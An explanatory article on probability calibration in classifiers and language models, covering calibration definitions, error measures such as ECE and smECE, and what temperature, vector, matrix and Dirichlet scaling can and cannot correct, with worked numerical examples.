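# Can temperature scaling calibrate multiclass and semantic-level confidence in language models?

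## What does it mean for a probability to be calibrated, and what does temperature scaling change?

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a machine-learning model attaches to its predictions. A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs or documents into a fixed set of classes and gives each class a probability. In neural networks, the probability of the chosen class is often higher than the share of choices that are right. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind those probabilities by one number, the temperature, which the user picks by trying the model on examples with known answers. Language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, compute their probabilities in the same way, so the same correction can be applied to them. However, a language model can word the same answer in many different ways, which is a difficulty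 that a photograph classifier does not have.

A probability is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. For example, it should rain on about 80 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast of rain. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, or 53 per cent, so those forecasts were a little low. This check needs a group of forecasts, because after any single forecast it either rains or it doesn't.

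Calibration matters most when someone has to act on a predicted probability. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the predicted probability is above 0.8. This holds only if events assigned a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

### From scores to probabilities

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

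pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change them. Each unit of difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

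### Three definitions of calibration

When there are more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. The loosest definition is confidence calibration, which requires that among predictions whose top class gets probability p, a fraction p are correct. Out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The probabilities of the other classes don't matter. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made temperature scaling popular, uses confidence calibration.

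Class-wise calibration applies the same test to each class separately. For every class k and value s, a fraction s of the inputs that receive probability s for class k must belong to class k. Full calibration applies the test to all classes at once. Among the inputs that receive the same probability vector, the class frequencies must equal that vector.

Suppose a three-class predictor gives every input the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its confidence is always 0.6 and it is right 60 per cent of the time, so it is confidence-calibrated. But it gives the second class a probability of 0.3 when the true frequency is 0.1, and the third class 0.1 when the true frequency is 0.3, so it fails the class-wise test and therefore the full test. This is a serious fault for some uses. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues,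 2019) gives the example of a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease.

Separating class-wise from full calibration takes a predictor with several different outputs. Silva Filho and colleagues constructed one with 40 inputs in four groups of ten. (Their text lists the class counts for three of the groups; the totals fix the remaining one, in the last row.)

| Predicted probabilities | Actual classes among ten inputs |
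|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |

Twenty inputs receive a probability of 0.4 for the first class, and 5 + 3 = 8 of them belong to it, a frequency of 0.4. The frequencies also match the predicted probabilities for every other class and value, so the predictor is class-wise calibrated. It is not fully calibrated, because none of the four rows has frequencies equal to its own vector. Class-wise calibration still holds because the errors in one row offset those in another.

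The predictor in the same table is class-wise calibrated but not confidence-calibrated, so the three definitions do not form a strict order of strength. In the top and bottom rows the confidence is 0.4, but the predictions there are right 4 + 3 = 7 times out of 20, or 0.35. Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare and treat the class-wise definition as generally the stronger of the two. Full calibration always implies both class-wise and confidence calibration.

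### Estimating the gap from data

No finite data set can show whether any of these definitions holds exactly, because a network almost never produces the same probability twice. The usual solution is to group similar confidences. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. For each bin, it takes the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A worked example in Silva Filho and colleagues has 30 predictions over three classes and uses five bins, with the lowest bin empty.

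| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| above 0.8, to 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The sum is (7 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.26 + 11 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05) / 30, or about 0.21. On average, the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

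The 0.21 depends on how the predictions are binned. With all 30 predictions in a single bin, the result is 0.18, and with a separate bin for each distinct confidence value, it is 0.31. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 accounts for much of the difference. It holds five predictions at 0.7, four of them right, and six at 0.8, only one of them right. The first group is underconfident and the second is badly overconfident, so they partly cancel when they share a bin. Thirty predictions is a very small sample, but Nixon and colleagues describe the same cancellation as a general flaw of fixed bins. They also note that the confidences of trained networks cluster near 1, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins determine most of the score.

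Nixon and colleagues proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE) in response. For each class, ACE sorts the inputs by the probability they receive for that class and cuts the sorted list into groups of equal size, so the bins are narrow where predictions are dense. It then averages the gaps over all groups and classes. ACE therefore differs from ECE both in its bins and in covering every class instead of only the top one. Equal-count bins can also be used on confidence alone, so it is worth checking whether a published "ACE" covers every class or only the top one. Names are also used loosely in this area. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that widely used code for static calibration error, the equal-width version of ACE, computes something other than what Nixon and colleagues defined. ACE is weaker when there are many classes, because most softmax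 probabilities are then close to zero and fill up the groups. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

How well a correction method appears to work can depend on the calibration measure. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed accuracy of its bin, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ECE dropped from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version of ECE computed class by class dropped only from 0.224 to 0.181.

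Smoothing avoids bins altogether. It is meant to address a defect in calibration error itself, which can jump when the predictions barely change, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) and others have described. Suppose half of all inputs are certain to be positive and the other half are certain to be negative. A predictor that gives every input a 0.5 probability of being positive has zero calibration error. If it instead gives 0.499 to the positives and 0.501 to the negatives, the error rises to about 0.5, because every input at 0.499 is positive and every input at 0.501 is negative.

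Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, fix this with a measure called smECE. For each prediction, they calculate the residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated probability. At every point between 0 and 1, they average the residuals, using a bell curve to give nearer predictions more weight. The score is the average absolute value of this smoothed residual across the range, weighted by how many predictions lie near each point. In the example above, the residuals of about +0.5 and −0.5 come from predictions only 0.002 apart, so they almost cancel and the score stays close to zero. The width of the bell curve, called the bandwidth, replaces the bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran set it by a rule, so the user doesn't have to choose it. On one data set, they report an smECE of 0.138, compared with 0.161 for ECE with 15 bins. Their method is for yes-or-no outcomes, but it applies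 directly to confidence calibration, where the outcome is whether the prediction was right.

Not all published smECE figures use that rule. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al., 2025), a study of language models, fixed the bandwidth at 0.05 so that its results would resemble an ECE with bins of that width. This makes the guarantee somewhat weaker, because the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones can exceed the reported score by up to 0.05.

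### Proper scores

Log-loss and the Brier score compare each prediction with its outcome, without grouping predictions. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The Brier score, which Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950, is the sum of the squared differences between the probability vector and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

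Proper scores are useful because they penalise errors in any part of the probability vector. For example, the predictor that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has perfectly calibrated confidence, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling noise. But its expected Brier score is 0.62, while a predictor that output the true frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) would get 0.54. The corresponding log-losses, using natural logarithms, are 1.12 and 0.90.

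Proper scores also penalise things other than miscalibration, because each splits into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the part due to differences between the predicted vector and the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive it. Refinement loss is the part due to giving the same vector to inputs of different classes. Here the Brier score of 0.62 divides into 0.08 of calibration loss and 0.54 of refinement loss. A drop in log-loss or Brier score may therefore come from better calibration, better separation of the classes, or both. One confident mistake can also dominate log-loss. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that this causes trouble when some labels in a data set are wrong, since a probability of zero on the supposed true class makes the loss infinite.

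The poor calibration of neural classifiers is surprising because most are trained on log-loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Guo and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence, but that confidence then exceeds its accuracy on new data. In one of their runs, test log-loss rose while test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

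### Calibration is not discrimination

Discrimination, which is closely related to refinement, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It matters a great deal for language models and is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

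Calibration is different from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. If a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer with confidence 0.5 in each, it is calibrated because half of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish them, so AUROC is 0.5. If its confidence is instead 0.99 in the right answer and 0.98 in the wrong one, AUROC is 1, but the model is badly calibrated because its average confidence is 0.985 and its accuracy is 0.5.

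A model can also do reasonably well on both counts. Lane compares a classifier that always gives 50 per cent with one that gives 80 per cent half the time and 20 per cent the other half, and is reliable at both values. If these percentages are confidences that an answer is right, both classifiers are perfectly calibrated with an overall accuracy of one half, but the second reaches an AUROC of 0.8. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

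### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling inserts one step before the softmax. It divides every logit by a positive number T:

pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For the logits (2, 1, 0) the effect is as follows.

| T | Logits after division | Probabilities | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, 2, 0) | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | 7.4 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 2.7 |
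| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | 1.6 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 flattens the distribution, and as T grows without limit, every class approaches the same probability. Lowering T below 1 sharpens the distribution, and as T approaches zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is equivalent to dividing the logits by T, which helps when a provider discloses only probabilities. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a system in each of its possible states at a given temperature.

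Fitting T requires labelled examples that the network did not train on. With its weights fixed, the network computes logits for these examples, and T is set to the value that gives the lowest average log-loss. The same T is then used for every future input. For example, if a two-class model always has a gap of 2 between its logits, its confidence is always 0.88. If it is right on 75 per cent of the held-out examples, log-loss is lowest when the confidence equals 0.75, which requires a temperature of about 1.82.

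With real data the logit gaps vary, and a computer searches for the best temperature. The search is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, and Mattei and Loureiro show that it has exactly one minimum as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. They also show that at this minimum the actual log-loss equals the expected log-loss, which is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident model has a higher actual loss than expected, and raising T closes the difference.

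If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero, so fitting T would make the model completely certain. This is most likely when the held-out set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make a model more confident.

The standard way to fit the temperature T is to minimize log-loss. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), instead choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. Nixon and colleagues found that the temperature with the lowest calibration error differs from the one with the lowest log-loss, so minimizing log-loss may not give the lowest ECE.

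Temperature scaling can still reduce expected calibration error (ECE) substantially. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network sorting small photographs into 100 classes from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9 per cent. It made no improvement on a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 1 per cent. These figures concern only the top class, and the held-out and test examples came from the same source.

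Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which does not change their order. A classifier therefore ranks the classes for each input the same way at every temperature, so its predicted class and accuracy stay the same. No temperature can correct a ranking that puts the second and third classes in the wrong order.

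## What can a single temperature not correct when there are several classes?

Dividing every logit by T keeps the classes in order, but it also restricts the probabilities in a stricter way. For any two classes i and j, the totals in the softmax cancel, which leaves

log(pᵢ(T) / pⱼ(T)) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T = (1/T) × log(pᵢ / pⱼ)

Temperature scaling multiplies the log-ratio of two class probabilities (the logarithm of one divided by the other) by the same factor, 1/T, for every pair of classes and every input. At T = 2, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1, and a tie remains a tie. A single temperature therefore cannot correct two pairs of classes, or two inputs, that need different factors.

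### Biases and mixed errors

A single temperature cannot correct a bias towards one class. For example, a model might always overstate the probability of class A relative to class B by a factor of three, much as a language model may favour one option letter in a multiple-choice test.

| True ratio of A to B | Model's ratio | Temperature that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2 |
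| 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | infinite |
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 | none |
| 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 0.5 |

Subtracting ln 3 from class A's logit would correct all four rows. This bias adds a constant to the log-ratio, which a temperature can only multiply.

Biases like this remain in real networks after temperature scaling. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, examined a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own temperature-scaled probabilities, so that the probabilities were calibrated for those labels by construction. In 170 of the 10,000 sets, ECE was higher than it was with the real labels. That is a p-value of 0.017, so at their 1 per cent threshold they could not reject confidence calibration. A test of class-wise calibration on the same network did reject it, with a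 p-value below 0.0001. The probabilities for class 2 were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for class 4 were off in the opposite direction. (The paper contradicts itself about which of the two classes was too high.)

A single temperature also fails when a model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. For example, a two-class model might have confidence 0.9 on half of its inputs and be right on 80 per cent of them, and have confidence 0.6 on the other half and be right on 70 per cent. Calibrating the first half requires a temperature of 1.59, and calibrating the second requires 0.48. Minimising log-loss over all the inputs gives T = 1.42, which lowers 0.9 to 0.82 and 0.6 to 0.57. ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, falls from 10 to about 8 percentage points, but the gap on the underconfident half grows from 10 to about 13.

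Such mixtures arise in very simple settings. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, analysed logistic regression, which computes a logit as a weighted sum of the input's features, on two classes whose features follow normal distributions. The true log-odds (the log-ratio between the two classes) then turn out to be quadratic in the model's logit s:

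log-odds = a·s² + b·s + c

Temperature scaling can only set b. This is enough when a and c are both zero, for example when the two classes are equally common and their logits have equal spread and means at equal distances on either side of zero. If the means are 2 and −2 and both variances are 8, b is 0.5 and T = 2 calibrates the model exactly. If the variance of the negative class is 4 instead, the log-odds become 0.0625s² + 0.75s − 0.10. The model is then overconfident at a logit of 2, where the true log-odds are 1.65, and underconfident at a logit of 8, where they are 9.9.

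With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, an input with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) starts with higher confidence than one with (0.58, 0.41, 0.01), but at T = 2 their confidences become 0.46 and 0.51. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC slightly.

### What the fitted temperature satisfies

Minimising log-loss finds the best value of one number, and calculus shows what that number matches. Write β for 1/T. For one held-out example with true class y, the log-loss is

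L(β) = log Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − βz_y

and its derivative is

dL/dβ = Σₖ pₖ(T)·zₖ − z_y

The sum is the average of the example's logits, weighted by the tempered probabilities (those computed after dividing the logits by T). At the minimum, the derivative averages to zero over the held-out examples, so at the best temperature the average expected logit under the tempered probabilities equals the average logit of the true class. If the model is overconfident, the expected logit is too high on average, and raising T shifts weight towards the lower logits until the two averages are equal. This is the same condition as the match between actual and expected log-loss in the previous section, because the log-probability of a class is β times its logit minus a term that all classes share.

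The second derivative of the loss is the variance of the logits under the tempered probabilities. Variance is never negative, so the loss cannot have several separate minima, but it may have no minimum at any finite temperature. If the true classes have lower logits on average than the unweighted mean of all the logits, the expected logit stays too high no matter how much T increases, and the best fit gives every class the same probability.

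Guo and colleagues derived the same condition using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the classes, so it is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally. Temperature scaling gives the held-out examples the probabilities with the highest total entropy among all those that satisfy the equation for the average logit. The labels therefore affect the fit only through one average, whereas full calibration would require predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies for every class at every probability vector.

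### A fit that spoils a correct confidence

The earlier predictor that always gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), has the right confidence but the wrong order for its last two classes. Its logits are ln 6, ln 3 and ln 1, or 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Under its own probabilities, the expected logit is 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × 1.10 = 1.40. The average logit of the true class is lower, at 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 1.18. T therefore has to rise to reduce the expected logit, and the two averages are equal at a temperature of about 2.3.

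| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.898 | 0.540 |
| Before scaling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.118 | 0.620 |
| After scaling, T ≈ 2.3 | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.209 | 1.052 | 0.625 |

The confidence was right and is now 14.5 percentage points too low. Class 2's probability was already three times its true frequency, and it rises further. Only class 3's probability moves towards its true frequency, which accounts for the drop in log-loss. Class 3 is the true class in 30 per cent of cases, and the log-loss in each of those cases falls by 0.73 when its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.209. The Brier score gets slightly worse because it penalises small probabilities for the true class less heavily than log-loss does.

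Choosing T by a different rule, one that sets average confidence equal to accuracy, would not solve the problem. Both are already 0.6, so T would stay at 1. The confidence would still be correct, but the errors in the other two classes would remain.

Adding a separate constant to each class's logit corrects the predictor exactly. Offsets of 0, ln(1/3) and ln 3 multiply the probabilities by 1, 1/3 and 3, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Minimising log-loss would find these offsets, because the loss's derivative with respect to class k's offset is zero when the average predicted probability of class k equals its share of the labels. This gives one condition per class instead of one for the whole data set.

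The repair is exact because this predictor gives every input the same vector. If a model's outputs vary, fixed offsets work as well only when every input needs the same correction factors. Offsets can also change the predicted class. The same three offsets turn (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) into about (0.16, 0.13, 0.71), which moves the prediction from class 2 to class 3. Accuracy rises if the model really has this bias and falls if the offsets only reflect noise in the held-out data.

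### What temperature does control

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature increases the entropy of a classifier's prediction on any single input, unless all the logits are equal. With β = 1/T, the derivative of entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits, so it cannot be positive. For the logits (2, 1, 0), entropy is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, and it approaches ln 3, or 1.10, as T grows.

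They also give a stronger version that does not depend on measuring uncertainty by entropy. As T rises, the probability of the top class falls or stays the same, and so does the combined probability of the top two classes, the top three and so on. Mathematicians call this relation majorisation. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the top two classes have a combined probability of 0.984, 0.910 and 0.814 at the same three temperatures. By most reasonable measures of uncertainty, a higher temperature therefore makes a classifier less certain about each input.

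Raising the temperature makes individual predictions less certain, but it can move their average over many inputs away from an even split. Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.255 on two out of three inputs and 0.99 on the rest, for an average of 0.5. At T = 2 these probabilities become 0.369 and 0.909, and the average rises to 0.55. Changing the temperature can therefore make a model's overall class shares wrong even if they were right before, which is why Mattei and Loureiro warn of unexpected effects on class proportions.

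They also show that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the model's original distribution for an input, provided that the original has a single most likely class and gives no class zero probability. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when outcomes follow another. In one of their examples, the model gives (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) and the target entropy is 0.9. The closest distribution has a temperature of about 2.7 and is roughly (0.12, 0.26, 0.62).

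This is a sound reason to use temperature if the model's only fault is overconfidence or underconfidence. But the theorem is about distance from the model's output, which may itself be far from the truth. The predictor (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same entropy as the true frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) because the two vectors contain the same three numbers, so any change to its entropy would create a mismatch.

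The last of these theorems locates temperature scaling among the linear scalers, which multiply the vector of logits by a matrix W and add a vector of offsets b. Mattei and Loureiro ask which linear scalers keep the same top class, or the same tie for the top, for every possible vector of logits. Their proof feeds in a few simple vectors:

- When all logits are zero, every class ties, so the offsets must all be equal.
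- Vectors in which several classes tie at 1 and the rest are 0 force all the off-diagonal entries within each column of W to be equal, and the diagonal entries to exceed them by one common amount β.
- A vector with a single 1 forces β to be positive.

The remaining scalers multiply the original logits by β and add a number that is the same for every class. Adding this number does not change the softmax output, so each scaler is equivalent to a temperature of T = 1/β. Any linear method that does more than set a temperature must therefore change the top class for some logits. The same result holds for scalers that work on log-probabilities, such as Dirichlet scaling.

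This result requires predictions to stay the same for every possible vector, but a model may not produce all of them. If a model's top two logits always differ by at least 1, adding 0.5 to one class's logit never changes a prediction, even though this isn't temperature scaling. Nonlinear methods can also keep every prediction and correct more than a single temperature can, for example by computing a different temperature for each input.

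### Classes that overlap

Overlapping classes are a harder case, because the right answer for some inputs is an even split between two classes. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that under certain conditions temperature scaling fails badly on such data, even when T is chosen using the true probabilities.

They make two assumptions about the model. It must fit its training data so well that the logit of the correct class exceeds every other logit by more than log k, where k is the number of classes, while the other logits all lie within a constant of one another. The logit of the correct class must also stay nearly constant in a small neighbourhood around many of the training points. As for the data, the classes must be roughly equal in size, and a fixed fraction of them must each overlap with at least one other class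 but no more than some fixed number. The number of classes must be large, and the number of training examples much larger still. If at least a share 1 − α of each overlapping class lies in the overlap, the expected KL divergence from the true probabilities is at least of the order of

(1 − α − 1/k) × log k

Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and in some region classes 1 and 2 are equally likely and the other 998 are impossible. If the training examples are scattered, many examples of class 1 have no example of class 2 close by. Near these, the model is almost certain of class 1 and gives class 2 about the same logit as the 998 impossible classes. If those 999 logits are exactly equal, they stay equal at every temperature, by the same log-ratio argument as before. Raising T therefore takes probability from class 1 but shares it equally among the other 999. The best temperature gives class 1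 its true probability of 0.5 but gives class 2 only about 0.0005.

At that compromise temperature, the KL divergence is 3.45, compared with 6.21 for giving all 1,000 classes the same probability. Chidambaram and Ge describe the temperature-scaled model as asymptotically no better than random, meaning that both divergences grow in proportion to log k. In this example, the best temperature is still much better than a uniform guess, but its predictions are very far from the true probabilities.

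It is less clear how often real networks meet these assumptions. Chidambaram and Ge trained an image network on three data sets and compared the average highest logit with the average second-highest. These were 14.6 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, and 18.6 and 5.5 on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100. Both gaps are far above log k, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for 100. However, averages don't show whether the gap holds for every training example. They also don't show whether the remaining logits lie close together, which the proof requires. If a network gives a blurred photograph of a cat a much higher logit for "dog" than for "lorry", a higher temperature will raise the probability of "dog" well above that of "lorry", and the damage is smaller.

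Extreme overconfidence is also less common than it was. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters of older image networks). The theorem applies only to models that fit their training labels with near certainty.

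Chidambaram and Ge also ran experiments comparing temperature scaling with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples with correspondingly blended labels. This discourages extreme confidence between training points. They prove that, under further conditions, a modified form of Mixup keeps the KL divergence bounded however much the classes overlap. One experiment used two classes of artificial data in 300 dimensions, with the class means at varying distances. In the others, they used photographs and switched a share of the training labels to a paired class. The last column of the table gives the log-loss from assigning every class the same probability, which is log k.

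| Data | Temperature scaling | Mixup | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, little overlap | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Two classes, heaviest overlap | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, no added label noise | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% label noise | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100, no added label noise | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% label noise | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |

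Several of the temperature-scaling results have a higher log-loss than equal probabilities would give, which should hardly be possible. With k classes, equal probabilities give a log-loss of log k. A high enough temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the best temperature can't do worse than log k on the held-out examples, and it should not do much worse on test data from the same source. A log-loss of 4.30 with two classes suggests that the search stopped long before it reached the best temperature. The cause may be a convergence fault, since fixed, that Berta and colleagues found in the original code by Guo and colleagues. Chidambaram and Ge state that their implementation follows the work of Guo and colleagues.

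The two-class experiment is also a poor test of the theorem, which describes a failure that needs many classes. With two classes, the correct probability in the overlap is close to 0.5 for each, and a very high temperature produces that. The theorem's proof does not depend on these experiments, but they are weak evidence for how much damage overlap does in practice.

### Why one number is often enough

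The strongest argument for temperature scaling is that a single number is hard to overfit. In the earlier example of a two-class model with constant confidence and 75 per cent accuracy, 500 held-out examples would give the fitted confidence a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 100 classes, a full matrix with offsets has 10,100 numbers to estimate, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out photographs for a 100-class problem. With so little data, a method that could in principle correct every bias may do worse than a temperature.

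A single temperature also seems able to correct most of the calibration errors of many networks. When Guo and colleagues allowed each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and they concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". After temperature scaling, ECE was below 3 per cent in 18 of their 19 combinations of network and data set. The exception, at 4.1 per cent, was on a set of news articles in 20 categories. But the network that Kull and colleagues tested would have scored nearly as well on ECE, even though its probabilities for individual classes were biased.

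Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, which is valuable when the classifier is already accurate. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning, applied to each class separately, raised the error rate of a 152-layer network from 22 to 48 per cent. With temperature scaling, the error rate stayed at 22 per cent because the method cannot change the predicted class. For this reason, Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix and Dirichlet scaling for very accurate classifiers. A less accurate model with a strong class bias has more to gain from a method that can change its predictions.

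Temperature scaling's good results come largely from overconfident image networks and do not carry over to every kind of classifier. Berta and colleagues compared correction methods on 65 tabular data sets, using seven types of model, including decision-tree ensembles and logistic regression. They found no statistically significant difference in log-loss between temperature scaling and no correction.

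## Do vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling do better?

A temperature multiplies every log-ratio by the same factor, so an obvious extension is to let the factor depend on the class. Guo and colleagues proposed two such maps alongside temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class k its own multiplier wₖ and its own offset bₖ:

pₖ = exp(wₖzₖ + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼzⱼ + bⱼ)

Vector scaling can be written as softmax(diag(w)z + b), where diag(w) is a matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Matrix scaling uses a full matrix W instead, giving softmax(Wz + b). Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed two years later, has the same form as matrix scaling but replaces the logits with the logarithms of the model's probabilities, giving softmax(W ln p + b). The user fits the parameters of all three methods in the same way as a temperature, by minimising log-loss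 on held-out examples.

The log-ratio of two classes i and j shows what each map can change.

| Map | log(pᵢ / pⱼ) after the correction |
|---|---|
| Temperature | (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T |
| Vector | wᵢzᵢ − wⱼzⱼ + bᵢ − bⱼ |
| Matrix | Σₖ (Wᵢₖ − Wⱼₖ)zₖ + bᵢ − bⱼ |
| Dirichlet | Σₖ (Wᵢₖ − Wⱼₖ) ln pₖ + bᵢ − bⱼ |

The offsets can remove a constant bias towards one class, which a temperature cannot. With a full matrix, the score of one class can also change the ratio between the probabilities of two others. Kull and colleagues give an example from a network that reads house numbers. One of the fitted weights raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to 8, and the network then confused the two digits 26 fewer times.

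### Where the Dirichlet map comes from

The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter αⱼ for each of the K classes, and its density is

f(p) = p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1) / B(α)

where B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Raising αⱼ makes vectors with a high pⱼ more common.

Now suppose that the vectors a model outputs for inputs of true class i follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αᵢ₁ to αᵢ_K, and that class i makes up a share πᵢ of all inputs. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of class i, given that the model has output p, is proportional to πᵢfᵢ(p). The logarithm of this product is

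ln(πᵢfᵢ(p)) = ln πᵢ − ln B(αᵢ) + Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) ln pⱼ

If Wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ − 1 and bᵢ = ln πᵢ − ln B(αᵢ), the right-hand side is row i of W ln p + b. Exponentiating each row and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives softmax(W ln p + b), so under the assumption, this map turns the model's output into the true class probabilities.

For example, take two equally common classes, A and B, and let p be the model's probability for A. Suppose the Dirichlet parameters are (1.5, 1) for inputs of class A and (1, 2.5) for inputs of class B. Then p has density 1.5p^0.5 for class A and 2.5(1 − p)^1.5 for class B, and predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 should be corrected to 0.95, 0.55 and 0.18. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because with two classes it always leaves 0.5 unchanged.

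Conversely, every choice of W and b corresponds to some set of Dirichlet distributions. Adding the same number to every entry in a column of W shifts all the class scores equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so we can always raise the entries of W above −1 to get valid Dirichlet parameters. Kull and colleagues fit W and b directly and do not claim that real outputs follow a Dirichlet distribution.

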